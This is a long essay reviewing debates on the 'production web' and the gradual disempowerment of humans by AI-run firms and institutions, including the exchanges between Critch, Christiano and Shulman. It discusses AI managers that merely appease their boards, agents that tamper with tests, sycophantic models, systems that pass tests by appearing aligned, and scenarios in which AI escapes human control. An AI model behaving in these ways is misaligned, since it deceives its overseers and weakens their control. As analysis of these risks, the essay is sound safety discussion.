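Controlling access to customers gives a government strong influence over the firms only while they want customers. Once the loop has closed, they no longer do, so a government that waited until then would have lost its best means of bargaining. It would still have land, ports, power lines and an army, but whether great powers would use them is a separate dispute.

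### A shutdown that would starve its own side

Dependence could build up without anybody choosing it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how people could lose control through a series of small decisions, each a sensible way to save time or money.

They may also lose the skills to take over again. Carvalho imagines a student deciding whether to learn programming just after an AI system has gone from beating half of human programmers to beating 85 per cent. She and many others choose something else. The same system might then beat 95 per cent of the next generation without improving, which gives firms another reason to automate. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment", because people and firms stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over.

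Suppose the production web supplies 80 per cent of a country's food, stockpiles would cover the gap for three months, and rebuilding farms and factories run by people would take three years. If the government switched off the web, its people would have only a fifth of their food for two years and nine months. No elected government could credibly threaten to do that to its voters, so the firms wouldn't need to make threats to keep the web running.

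But a government could close the factories that build more factories and leave the food supply running, instead of switching everything off. It could also take over the firms and keep them going. Carvalho notes that states took control of factories in major wars, and that Henry Ford's plants switched from making cars to making bombers.

Seizure works only if the management software obeys its new owner. The opaque goals in the 2021 story make that doubtful, but in Critch's 2024 version the AI systems may obey their users fully, so a court order transferring ownership might be enough. A reserve of farms run by people would also help. A very rich economy could easily afford one, but the government would have to set it up before most voters saw a need for it.

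### Firms that pay for their own defense

Rich firms can spend money on lobbying, political patronage and persuasion. Carvalho thinks they would have unusual leverage during mass automation, because income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed welfare payments. Governments would have to negotiate with the AI companies for the money, which would give the companies influence over government spending. The companies' publicity could be honest, since the firms in Critch's story do supply cheap goods.

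Firms also lobby against one another. A steelmaker and a car company want opposite things from a steel tariff, and there is no reason replacing their managers with software should change that. AI-run firms would, however, share an interest in being free to operate without people in charge. Lobbying tends to work best on technical questions that few voters follow. Approval rules for AI managers might be such a question at first, but voters would hardly ignore them after most people had lost their jobs.

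### Oil, tobacco and colonies

Critch and Russell use historical comparisons to make this failure of opposition plausible. They argue, for example, that the fossil fuel industry is hard to shut down because oil companies in many countries interfere with regulation. The example shows that an industry can continue for decades after most people know it does harm, even when people own it, work in it and could vote to restrict it.

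But people keep buying fuel because they need it, and much of the opposition to restrictions comes from drivers and miners as well as companies. Governments have also had some success where a substitute was available, as when Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. The comparison is therefore better evidence that dependence makes an industry hard to restrict than that lobbying does.

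The tobacco industry had money and influence, but nobody needs cigarettes to live. Kulveit and colleagues, who also use this example, describe how the industry worked to influence both public policy and people's attitudes. Its money delayed restrictions for several decades, but it largely lost in the end, and the share of American adults who smoke has fallen by more than two thirds since the mid-1960s. A delay that long might be enough for an AI industry if, as Critch and Russell suggest, it could move much faster than oil companies do.

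Colonies are the closest comparison to a closed loop. Many began dependent on a home country, and some became self-sufficient enough to revolt. But colonists had leaders, grievances and a shared wish to leave, while the firms in version 1a have no common plan. The home country also tended to survive, as Britain did when it lost its American colonies and continued to trade with them.

Carvalho's precedent is the experience of the people colonization harmed most, those who already lived on the land that settlers wanted. Their experience fits Critch's ending better than a colonial revolt does, because the production web also takes land and water that people need. But colonial governments took land and children deliberately, and nobody in version 1a intends anything like that.

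### Why institutions have served people

Most of these answers depend on governments wanting to act. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have served their people largely because they needed them, and that AI could end that need.

People influence the systems they live under deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also influence those systems by being necessary to them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

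In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labor for over a century, so the economy has to produce much of what people want. States have also needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence helped make states more responsive. A state that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs motivated soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

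AI could end these needs one by one. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and surveillance software and autonomous weapons could replace many police officers and soldiers. AI systems could also draft and interpret laws until citizens needed an AI to understand them. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring their results.

The main evidence comes from rentier states, which rely more on income such as oil revenue than on taxes from their citizens. Their citizens take less part in politics, and their rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. The paper *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax the use of AI soon, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

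This evidence is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it remained one. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens little political power but generous benefits, so those citizens seem comfortable rather than deprived. All of these states still need people to some extent, so none of them fully tests the argument.

Pensioners are hard to explain on this argument, because most of them neither work nor fight. Carvalho reports that poverty among older Americans fell from 30 to 13 per cent between 1967 and 2000, that higher Social Security benefits can explain the whole decline, and that abolishing the program would be politically unthinkable. Pensioners' votes evidently protect them, at least in a state that still needs their children to work and fight.

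Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In the absolute kind, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, which Kulveit and colleagues think could plausibly end in extinction. The production web is one way the economic part of gradual disempowerment could happen, but it could also happen without firms forming a closed loop.

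### How the losses could feed one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which the economy, the state and culture might keep one another in check can also spread harm between them. Although voters can use the state to restrain companies, companies can use their money to change the law and public opinion. Each success gives companies more money or more favorable laws, which help them in the next attempt.

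Using one system to repair another can also weaken people's control over the system doing the repair. Suppose wages collapse and the government taxes AI firms to support everybody. People have an income again, but they lose the leverage they had as taxpayers, and the state gains leverage over them. If the state also protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they hear about the state.

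There is also a cultural danger. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep producing and spreading it without human followers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise sceptical set of notes, calls this a great point.

*Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* compares arguments about people losing power to a shell game, because the replies often move the difficult part of the problem somewhere else. When someone says that automation will take away people's economic power, others reply that the state will redistribute the money. When the first person says that the state will have less reason to do so, the others reply that culture and democratic institutions will make it.

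Still, relying on one system is reasonable if that system is strong. The connections between the systems could also help people. Kulveit and colleagues accept that all three systems serve people fairly well today, so voters with money could use the state to protect their money, and use their money to protect their votes. A decline would most likely begin with the loss of wages.

Much therefore depends on whether people could live on what they own, perhaps with AI advisers to invest it for them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those families remained very comfortable, so the example shows a loss of power more than a fall into poverty. Relying on property would also become riskier, because in a world without jobs, people who lost their investments could not earn the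 money back by working.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes the objection further. It argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people, because the leaders of states and companies would notice that they were losing control and correct their AI systems. Defenders of the scenario reply that a government's AI would serve the institution rather than its nominal leader. For example, Britain's tax office collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. However, Parliament won that control through conflict. Charles I was beheaded after a civil war and James II lost his throne, so the example supports a violent takeover about as well as a gradual one.

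### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although new technologies have often provoked movements, counter-movements and changes of direction. He doesn't expect the result to be peaceful, and thinks the prospect of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before it arrives.

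A small equation shows how far this objection can go. Let $x_t$ be the percentage of their influence that people have lost by year $t$. Each year automation takes another $a$ points, earlier losses cause further losses at a rate $b$, and opposition wins influence back at a rate $r$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a + b\,x_t - r\,x_t.$$

Suppose that each year people lose 2 percentage points of their influence, plus 5 per cent of the total they have already lost. These rates are invented. Without opposition, people would lose all their influence in about 26 years. If opposition reversed 10 per cent of the accumulated loss each year, the loss would level off at 40 per cent, so at these rates moderate opposition would be enough to prevent a total loss.

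But Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would become less able to resist as they lost influence. Replacing $r\,x_t$ with $r\,x_t(1 - x_t/100)$ represents this. With this change, $r = 0.10$ no longer stops the loss at any level. With $r = 0.20$, the loss levels off at about 17 per cent unless a shock pushes it past about 58 per cent, after which the same willingness to resist can't stop it and it continues until people have no influence left. Jedlička gives good reasons to think that $r$ is above zero, but nobody knows how large it is or how quickly it would weaken.

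*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores people's effective influence from 0 to 1, and treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of getting it back. Dependence alone does not have to lead to permanent disempowerment. For example, a country can import most of its food and still govern itself.

### Institutions that weaken from within

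A court or a board could lose the ability to object even if people still held every seat. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026) argue that AI has this effect on courts, universities and the press when people use it exactly as its makers intended.

In Hartzog and Silbey's account, staff who hand their work to AI do not develop the skills they would have learned by doing it and passed on to others. Rules also become hidden in software, where nobody can argue about them. A patient whose insurer uses AI to screen medical bills may learn only that her costs have risen. Finally, people who deal with software instead of colleagues get less practice at handling disagreement. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting what turned out to be a false warning of American missiles.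 They doubt that an AI would ever take such a risk.

This is a problem for the idea that regulators could use AI to audit AI-run firms. After ten years, a regulator might have nobody on staff who could tell whether the audits were right. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that something similar could happen inside firms, where people may at first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win even though their work no longer reflects human values very well, counting the firms with a "human in the loop" would not reveal the change.

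Hartzog and Silbey's argument doesn't depend on AI-run firms, a closed loop or even much competition. They fear that public institutions will collapse and power will pass to whoever is strongest. That collapse could make a production web harder to stop, but it would not in itself mean human extinction.

Part of their argument conflicts with Critch's. They say that AI makes things up, only looks backwards and rarely has original ideas, whereas the production web requires AI that manages companies better than people do. Software that ruined every organization using it would ruin the firms too. The two arguments are still partly compatible, because a court keeps its jurisdiction even if its software is bad, whereas a firm would lose customers. The point about lost skills doesn't depend on AI being bad, and it becomes stronger as AI improves.

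They also claim too much when they call the damage inevitable. They mention proposals to introduce AI only where a named person remains accountable and staff can check its work, but reply that people under pressure will take shortcuts. Many will, but institutions have rules largely because people take shortcuts. A survey they cite found that about half of the workers who received careless AI output from a colleague thought that colleague less capable, which is far from institutional collapse.

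### An elite that no longer needs anybody

In Carvalho's own worst case, which he presents as a tail risk, very few people remain in charge of the economy. He argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they feared riots and strikes. AI would weaken both threats. A strike costs a factory owner nothing if the factory doesn't employ the strikers, and surveillance makes unrest easier to prevent. He cites research that found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and that it helped them suppress further unrest.

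The rich might eventually stop trading with everyone else. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays taxes, and buys food and services with the profit. With advanced AI, it could make robots instead and have them farm, cook and clean on its land. The government would have no sales to tax, and the measured economy could shrink while the family lived better than before.

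This is almost the reverse of the production web, in which trade grows and even the owners lose control. Most people would face deprivation, and Carvalho thinks the elite might eventually see no reason for them to exist.

One objection is that this outcome requires the elite to abandon everybody else when supporting them would be very cheap. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, 1 per cent of it would equal everything the world produces now. A few generous owners could feed everybody, unless the other owners stopped them. Carvalho answers that families who live apart from the rest of society will lose the empathy and shared identity that generosity depends on. Even if he is wrong, everybody else would be comfortable only for as long as the owners chose to keep giving.

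The two scenarios also call for conflicting remedies. Carvalho relies heavily on competition policy to prevent a few AI companies from gaining too much power, while in Critch's story competition among many firms pushes people out. Breaking up one dominant AI company into ten would reduce its owners' political influence, but each of the ten would have a stronger reason to act without waiting for its board.

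## The case that well-aligned AI systems would prevent it

After Critch published his post on 31 March 2021, several readers objected that humans would keep control of the production web if every firm's AI manager did what its owners wanted. Such a manager would still automate the factory, buy from the fastest suppliers and reinvest most of the profit, as Critch describes. But it would also hand over the owners' money when they asked for it and, because they want to go on living, warn them if the firm was helping to use up the air they breathe. A long argument followed in the comments.

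If the objection is right, people would still stop running firms, since loyal AI managers would replace them just as quickly as disloyal ones, but the firms would not then take the land, water and air that people need. Single-single alignment would therefore prevent deprivation and extinction, though people might still end up comfortable and powerless.

### What a loyal manager would do

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, thought that Critch's disasters happen because the management assistants and DAOs do not serve their own users, which is the ordinary misalignment problem that researchers already study with a single AI. She agreed that a world of many AI systems could bring extra difficulties. Systems aligned with different people might fall into a tragedy of the commons, where individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. Aligned systems might also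 have to compete with misaligned ones already in use, so making them safe could not reduce their capability much. But she did not find either difficulty in Critch's stories as written.

Critch asked her whether she was inferring the systems' misalignment from the bad ending or could point to a decision that went against an owner's wishes. If she could point to one, he would explain how a loyal system might have made the same decision.

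Christiano replied that the stories describe too few decisions for anyone to check them. He then asked what a loyal manager would do at each stage of the plot. Why would a firm aim to maximize production if its shareholders want something else? When the board begins to worry, why doesn't the manager explain the situation? When food and oxygen run short, why do machines that can secure electricity for factories fail to secure food for their owners?

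He accepted that competition makes firms produce and reinvest a lot. But firms run by people also compete to produce, and most of what they make eventually turns into things people want. Competition does not determine what a society does with the proceeds.

Christiano saw only a couple of ways the story could continue. The loyal managers might hand over to disloyal successors, which would be ordinary misalignment again. Or they might want to help people but lose business whenever they did, in which case he wanted Critch to name the trade-off. A firm could gather resources exactly as its rivals do and still let its shareholders decide how to use them, since the right to withdraw money costs the firm nothing until a shareholder uses it.

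Another reader pointed out that raising a company's share price is different from benefiting its shareholders. Suppose a firm earns an extra billion dollars by polluting, and the pollution does 500 dollars of damage to each of ten million residents. A resident who owns a ten-millionth of the firm gains 100 dollars but loses 500, while one who owns a thousandth gains a million dollars and loses the same 500.

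The resident's case shows that "loyal" is ambiguous. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts an AI system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives the party intends it to pursue. By that definition, a board that intends only to raise the share price could have a perfectly aligned manager that poisons the shareholders. Christiano's objection works only if managers care about what their owners want as people. But even such a board presumably doesn't want to suffocate, so the ambiguity explains pollution more easily than extinction.

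### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch's main reply was that Christiano treated alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Critch treats it as a quantity, because research will make systems more aligned but not perfectly aligned. He warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, not 1.

Applied to a firm, this could mean that each decision preserves 99.99 per cent of what the owners want and that the losses multiply. After 1,000 decisions, about 90 per cent is left. If the board meets every 1,000 decisions and corrects the losses, the figure never falls much below 90 per cent. But if the manager becomes a hundred times faster and the board meets no more often, the manager makes 100,000 decisions between meetings, and less than 0.01 per cent is left by the next one. In this simple model,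 a level of alignment that is good enough for a slow firm becomes useless if the firm speeds up and its oversight does not.

Losses don't always multiply, though. An accountant who gets one entry in 10,000 wrong makes about 100 mistakes in a million entries, and the books are still nearly right. Multiplication fits better when each step builds on the one before, as it does when AI systems design their successors. In a later discussion, one writer imagined an AI that offers its owner a more capable successor and honestly discloses that the successor has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. An owner who accepts seven such offers in a row has about a 48 per cent chance of ending up with an aligned system.

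Critch added that small shortfalls would consistently favor simple aims, such as production, over complicated ones, such as protecting human values, because firms find it easier to strike bargains over simple aims. Each round of deals therefore advances the simple aims while the complicated ones fall behind.

Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he thought the managers in the story had very little of it. In his view, they know they could do something much better for their owners and don't care. To him, a system that keeps its board content with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of what alignment research is trying to prevent.

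A third participant suggested that Critch and Christiano were picturing different check-ins. If a small team can correct the manager in a couple of days, the manager was only slightly misaligned to begin with, as Critch supposed. If correcting it takes a large fraction of the original training effort, Christiano's description fits better.

Critch's reply explains how decisions could get worse while the manager obeys the board. The board asked for speed, the manager warned that quality would suffer, and the board accepted the trade-off. But the board did not consent to its members' deaths by agreeing to skip meetings. A manager with even a modest concern for its owners would have a reason to call an unscheduled meeting long before the oxygen ran out.

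*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) offers a way to express how much concern would be enough. In its model of several AI systems that give people part of their resources, system $i$ puts a weight $\alpha_i$ on how well people do. People's share of resources falls to a level $x_h$ or below in finite time if any system that holds resources has

$$\alpha_i \leq \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + u'_H(x_h)}.$$

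Here $u'_H(x_h)$ is the benefit people would get from a little more when their share is $x_h$, and $\kappa$ can be read as what the same amount is worth to the AI. If a unit of resources is worth 1 to the AI and 9 to people, the threshold is 0.1. If people are desperate and the unit is worth 99 to them, the threshold falls to 0.01. A slightly aligned AI would therefore let people become poor but would stop taking from them at some point, whereas an AI with no concern for them would not stop.

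This result partly supports both sides. Partial alignment can protect people from the worst outcome, as Christiano would expect. But it has to hold for every system with resources, because a single bad one is enough to reduce people's share, however well aligned the others are on average. The same work also contains an example in which moderate alignment makes matters worse. Inefficient halting, where a system stops although continuing would be better, occurs in more situations with a moderately aligned AI than with an unaligned one, and disappears only above a threshold of alignment. Small improvements in alignment may therefore not always help.

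### How quickly would people fall behind?

Firms that care about people have to spend something on them, so rivals that spend nothing could grow faster. Critch thought that these rivals, which use their resources only to acquire more, would tend to win. Christiano replied that they would win extremely slowly. He wrote that if people save 99 per cent of their income on average and you save 95 per cent, your share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold.

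This can be worked out exactly if all wealth earns the same return, so that a person's wealth grows in proportion to the fraction $s$ of income that she saves. When an economy with an average savings rate of $\bar s$ has grown by a factor $G$, her share is the original share multiplied by

$$G^{\,s/\bar s\,-\,1}.$$

For $s = 0.95$, $\bar s = 0.99$ and $G = 10{,}000$, she keeps 69 per cent of her initial share, so Christiano's rough figure overstates the loss. She would lose half only after growth of about 28 million-fold. But a person who saves 25 per cent, which Christiano gives as today's global rate, keeps only 0.1 per cent of her share. She has lost nearly all her economic influence, although she is about ten times richer than at the start. Her ability to feed herself depends on whether the price of food and land has risen more than tenfold.

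Neither rate quite fits a society that supports its people at a steady standard of living, because its spending stays the same while its income grows. Suppose it begins by spending three quarters of its income and never spends more than that amount. If its initial wealth is 1 and the return is $r$, its wealth after time $t$ is

$$W(t) = 0.75 + 0.25\,e^{rt}.$$

The society saves 25 per cent at first. By the time the wider economy has grown 55-fold, it saves 95 per cent, and after 10,000-fold growth it still has about 27 per cent of its initial share. If its people gradually raise their spending to two and a half times the original amount, they keep about 18 per cent. Such a society is much closer to Christiano's careful saver than to the one who loses everything.

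However, nearly all of its loss happens early. Its share falls to about a third by the time the economy has grown tenfold, and it barely changes after 55-fold growth. Critch agreed that supporting people costs very little in the long run. He disagreed about the early stage, when ruthless competitors might gain enough of a lead to take control, and that is the right stage to worry about on these numbers.

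Two assumptions make the early loss look larger than it would probably be. The rivals save 99 per cent from the first day, which no large group of owners does now, and the society starts out spending most of its income. If AI had first made the society ten times richer, the same standard of living would take 7.5 per cent of its income, and it would lose none of its share. A third assumption, that the society owns capital it can live on, makes the loss look smaller. A worker with no savings has no share to preserve when her wages disappear.

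Taxes matter most to that worker. Suppose a tax takes 10 per cent of the income of people who save 99 per cent of what they earn, and gives it to people who save 25 per cent. The low savers' share of wealth would then level off at about 4 per cent instead of shrinking towards nothing, and they would receive about 13 per cent of all income, including the transfers. In a very large economy that would be plenty to live on. Christiano noted that taxes today usually move far more than this from high savers to low savers. He guessed that Critch had in mind low-tax countries winning out, and answered that this would be even slower and would matter less than the property that countries seize from one another in wars.

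Christiano supported his view with an argument from the blog of Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future. Shulman imagined two civilizations racing across space. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives, while the other, which he calls the Locusts, only wants to spread as fast as it can. The first civilization can spread almost as fast as the Locusts and start creating happy lives once there is nowhere left to go. Its self-copying probes only have to carry some extra instructions, perhaps a billionth of the data on board. In Shulman's illustration, they travel 9,999,999,999.99 light-years while the Locusts travel 10 billion.

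Even a tiny handicap would decide a race that went on forever, but Shulman argues that this race would end because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies out of reach. He also expects the instructions to stay intact during the trip, because computers can compare copies and correct errors far better than living things can. The economist Robin Hanson agreed with the reasoning but noted that acting on it takes a lot of foresight and self-control.

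The comparison works well for owners who can wait, but less well for people, who have to eat throughout the race. Shulman's probes carry a plan to create happy lives later, whereas an economy that put off supporting people until it had finished growing would have nobody left to support. The cost of supporting people is therefore more like the fixed spending in the calculation above than an extra file on a probe. It is larger than Shulman's trillionth, though still small once an economy is rich.

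### A culture that its rivals copy

When asked where the ruthless competitors would get their advantage, Critch described two cultures, A and B, that have powerful AI and want to preserve human values. A subculture within A comes to value efficient business above everything else, but the change is too subtle to alarm the leaders of either culture. The subculture makes A more productive, for example by building fully automated companies, and A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders are too weak to suppress the subculture, so B lets a similar one grow. Eventually the people in these subcultures, who don't mind if humanity disappears, lose control of their own lives too.

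This version differs from the original production web because its AI systems are loyal and the people they serve cause the problem. Critch later described a similar scenario, "industrial dehumanization," in 2024.

Christiano asked why the subculture would win. People who care about human flourishing can invest their money just as people who want power for its own sake do, and use the returns later. If the subculture gained its lead by using unreliable AI that others refused to use, the cause would still be misalignment. If it gained its lead by spending less on people, the lead would grow slowly, as the savings calculation showed.

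Critch answered that the easiest way for the other groups to gain influence is often to invest in the subculture or imitate it. Each time they do, more organizations value only power, and those organizations can cooperate because they want the same thing. He took the point about cooperation from Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, who had suggested that groups with uniform values might beat groups with mixed values. For instance, a laboratory that shares its users' values can give them its research freely, while one with different values may hold it back to get a better price.

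Christiano did not accept that firms in a production web share values in this sense, because each wants profit and influence for itself. He asked Critch for a concrete example of how Chinese and American widget industries would cooperate to produce more widgets, and do so better than the two countries cooperate with each other. An American firm that gave its methods to a Chinese rival would fall behind one that sold them, and selling them at a good price would also benefit the United States.

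Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other lower prices. Economists know the benefit of such agreements well. Suppose one monopoly makes a part at no cost and sells it to another, which sells finished goods to customers who will buy $100 - p$ of them at a price of $p$ dollars. If each firm sets its own price to maximize its own profit, the goods sell for 75 dollars and the firms earn a total of 1,875 dollars. If they bargain and set the price together, the goods sell for 50 dollars and the firms earn a total of 2,500 dollars.

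So firms can gain by cooperating, and better negotiators would cooperate more often. But customers also gain, because they pay 25 dollars less, and both countries gain if their citizens own the firms. In this example, the industries don't work against the people they belong to. Critch then said he planned to gather the confusions in the thread into a new post, and the request for a concrete case of industries working against their own countries was still unanswered.

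Lobbying might be a better candidate. Widget makers in both countries would benefit if neither government required human approval of their decisions. The American firms could tell Washington that China is about to drop the requirement, while the Chinese firms tell Beijing the same about the United States. They wouldn't need to share secrets or give up profit. The owners might be pleased, because each would prefer fewer rules for his own firm. But this would only work if both governments lacked honest advisers. A loyal AI working for the American government could report that the firms in both countries were saying the same thing.

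### Could loyal AI systems negotiate the missing agreement?

Christiano conceded that an aligned AI isn't automatically good at bargaining, so owners with loyal managers could still suffer from a bargaining failure. One participant asked why several of these managers, reasoning alike, wouldn't take the problem to their boards, propose a joint plan, and then arrange it with the other companies.

Kosoy thought well-aligned AI systems could probably prevent this outcome. She took Critch to be arguing that researchers should work out how to build cooperative AI, because making an AI safer makes it somewhat less capable, and competing firms will gradually give up safety for capability unless their systems can make deals to stay safe. She thought this argument had merit but left out that the owner of a loyal AI can ask it to do that research. She also argued that an uncooperative system would have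 a reason to make itself cooperative, as long as it saw some chance that its rivals would do the same.

AI managers may have an advantage over human boards here, because they could read each other's programs. Critch's research interests include open-source game theory, which studies players who can do this. In the two-firm game about check-ins, suppose both managers run a program that keeps the check-ins only if the other firm's program will keep them too. Neither can cheat a partner that has read its program, so the programs act as an enforceable agreement. Critch mentions the self-executing contracts of digital currencies as an early version of such transparency. In practice, a firm would also have to prove that the program it shows is the one it runs, and nobody can yet inspect a large neural network and identify its goals with much confidence.

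A commenter offered a case where bargaining fails even though the two AI systems are mostly loyal. Each gives 90 per cent weight to human values and 10 per cent to controlling resources, and each has learned to make the best response to the other. If ruthless competition is the only stable outcome, they compete until the Earth is uninhabitable. The same commenter saw problems with the example, because an AI that does what people would approve of on reflection would not play the game this way. A system that bargains badly should also be bad at acquiring resources, since it would end up in wasteful fights.

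The production web scenario assumes that firms are very good at bargaining over steel but very bad at bargaining over survival. Critch's distinction between simple and complicated aims partly explains this, since a contract for steel has a price and a delivery date that both sides can check. But a rule about board meetings could be just as easy to write down, such as "ten hours of review for every major decision", even if it is harder to tell whether the board really understood what it reviewed.

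Another participant described how loyal AI military advisers could cause a war. Leaders see that their AI systems excel at many tasks and wrongly assume they also excel at strategy. The systems sincerely recommend automatic threats, a crisis triggers them, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman replied that a system good enough to be given such power should be able to forecast the danger and would warn its leaders. He also thought the more important coordination problems come earlier, between people still developing AI. By the time loyal and highly capable AI negotiators exist, the dangerous part of the race may be over.

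The debate resumed in 2025, after Kulveit and colleagues published their argument about gradual disempowerment. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) proposes that governments require AI developers to give outside companies enough access to adjust a model to a particular customer's interests, without releasing the model publicly. People could then choose whom to trust with the alignment of their own AI, instead of relying on the firm that built it.

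*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that giving every person a loyal AI representative would help at the margin but wouldn't be enough, because representatives might only make people better at keeping up with the competition that is replacing them. Its author therefore wants developers to prioritize the skills that help AI systems coordinate. To avoid a free-for-all, a reader proposed in reply that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI with that citizen's values, and that these AI systems debate under fixed rules in a parliament as large as the population.

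That design depends on the representatives having equal power. If people bought their own, the richest could afford representatives that made them richer still, and everyone else could lose influence even if every representative was loyal. The parliament would also need authority over the firms, or they could ignore its agreements.

One defender of the gradual-disempowerment argument admitted he was uncertain and said the dispute depends on whether collective problems get easier to solve as everybody gets smarter. Climate change suggests that good advice isn't enough, since governments have had detailed scientific warnings for decades and have done less than the warnings call for. But much of the harm from emissions falls on other countries and later generations, whereas the last stage of Critch's story would kill the owners and their families. Loyal advisers would find it easier to make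 people care about that danger.

Critch and his critics mainly disagreed about whether more researchers should work on alignment or on coordination. A reader of Critch's stories and a similar one by Christiano, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, remarked that each depends on failures of both alignment and coordination, and becomes implausible if people fix either. Critch agreed. Christiano's story describes what he expects if alignment turns out to be hard.

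### How loyal are AI systems today?

Critch expected alignment to attract plenty of effort because trillion-dollar companies want their products to follow instructions. He said he would change his mind if those companies stopped trying to align their systems. Christiano answered that in Critch's story the companies try and fail. He also expected the commercial pressure to weaken too early, since customers would be reasonably happy with a system that seems to do a good job, pleases the board and passes every audit that people can understand.

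Experience since then supports Christiano on this point. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users too much. The company had trained it partly on users' approval of its answers. Programmers have also found that AI agents sometimes pass tests by tampering with them or by writing code that works only for the tested cases. These systems pleased the people judging them without doing what those people wanted, which resembles the "merely appeasing" that worries the board members in Critch's story. OpenAI could fix the flattery quickly because millions of users could see it, but a flaw in how a manager weighs the distant effects of a mine would be much harder to notice.

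Such failures don't show that a system would take control from its owners. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a system would need both the ability to undermine human control and a propensity to use that ability against people's intentions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* makes the same distinction and adds that sufficient safety measures might let owners keep control of a misaligned system, although researchers disagree about whether such measures can hold a highly capable one. The objection to Critch's story can therefore succeed without perfect loyalty, but only if either loyalty or control lasts as systems improve. Results from today's systems can't establish that.

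Competition could also change which systems survive. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models an aligned AI as leaving $m(1-c)$ copies of itself, where $c$ is the reduction caused by alignment, and a self-directed AI as leaving $m(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the penalty people impose by refusing to fund or deploy it. Alignment spreads as long as $\pi$ is larger than $c$. If alignment reduces copies by 5 per cent and the penalty is 20 per cent, aligned systems leave 95 copies for every 80 left by self-directed ones. But commercial incentives favor aligned systems only to the extent that buyers can detect self-directed ones, which might pass tests by appearing aligned. If the tests caught only one in five, the average penalty would fall to 4 per cent and self-directed systems would spread slightly faster.

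Better detection would not deal with owners who want the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that somebody could instruct an AI system to undermine human control out of malice, emotional attachment to AI systems, or a belief that people should have less control over AI. According to the report, it is very uncertain how common such motives are and whether people who have them could direct future systems. Critch's subculture consists of roughly this kind of person, and a perfectly loyal AI would help them.

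## The case that human institutions would adapt in time

A production web would take time to form, and governments could use that time to stop it. Even if some AI systems pursued the wrong goals, or served owners who did not care about anyone else, people might notice and restrain the firms before the loop closed. Shulman bases this hope on the power of a few large states, while the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base it on how slowly organizations change. Others expect rival AI systems to keep one another in check.

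### States that are strong enough to stop it

In his argument in the comments under Critch's 2021 post, Shulman put the annual output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than 40 trillion dollars and China's at more than 14 trillion, in a world economy of more than 130 trillion. Together, that would be about 42 per cent of the total. However, the world figure seems to be adjusted for local prices, while the figure for China is not. At market exchange rates, the world economy was about 85 trillion dollars in 2020, so these states produced nearly two thirds of it. Their share of the AI and computing industries was even larger.

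Such governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Shulman expects their AI advisers to warn them that unregulated competition would kill everyone, including the leaders. The advisers would also help officials find and suppress any AI company that tried to overthrow their government.

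Even if the boards of hundreds of firms can't agree to keep their check-ins, two or three governments could agree to require them at every firm they control.

Shulman adds that large states could give up a great deal for safety and still stay ahead of smaller ones. As an invented example, suppose a group of large states has ten times the AI capacity of its nearest outside rival. The group's safety rules limit its growth to 30 per cent a year, while the rival grows by 60 per cent. The rival would catch up in about eleven years, or in a little over five if it doubled its capacity every year.

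Shulman acknowledges that his argument fails if small firms or countries can match the great powers in AI or in weapons of mass destruction before the great powers can stop them. Kapoor and Narayanan give a reason to doubt the argument for software. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they write that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. But a production web also needs mines, power stations and factories, which a small country can't get by downloading a model.

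Shulman's argument also needs AI advisers loyal enough not to lie to their governments about a coming catastrophe, so it partly depends on the case for alignment. Human scientists could give the same warning, but leaders might trust them less than an adviser that had been right about everything else.

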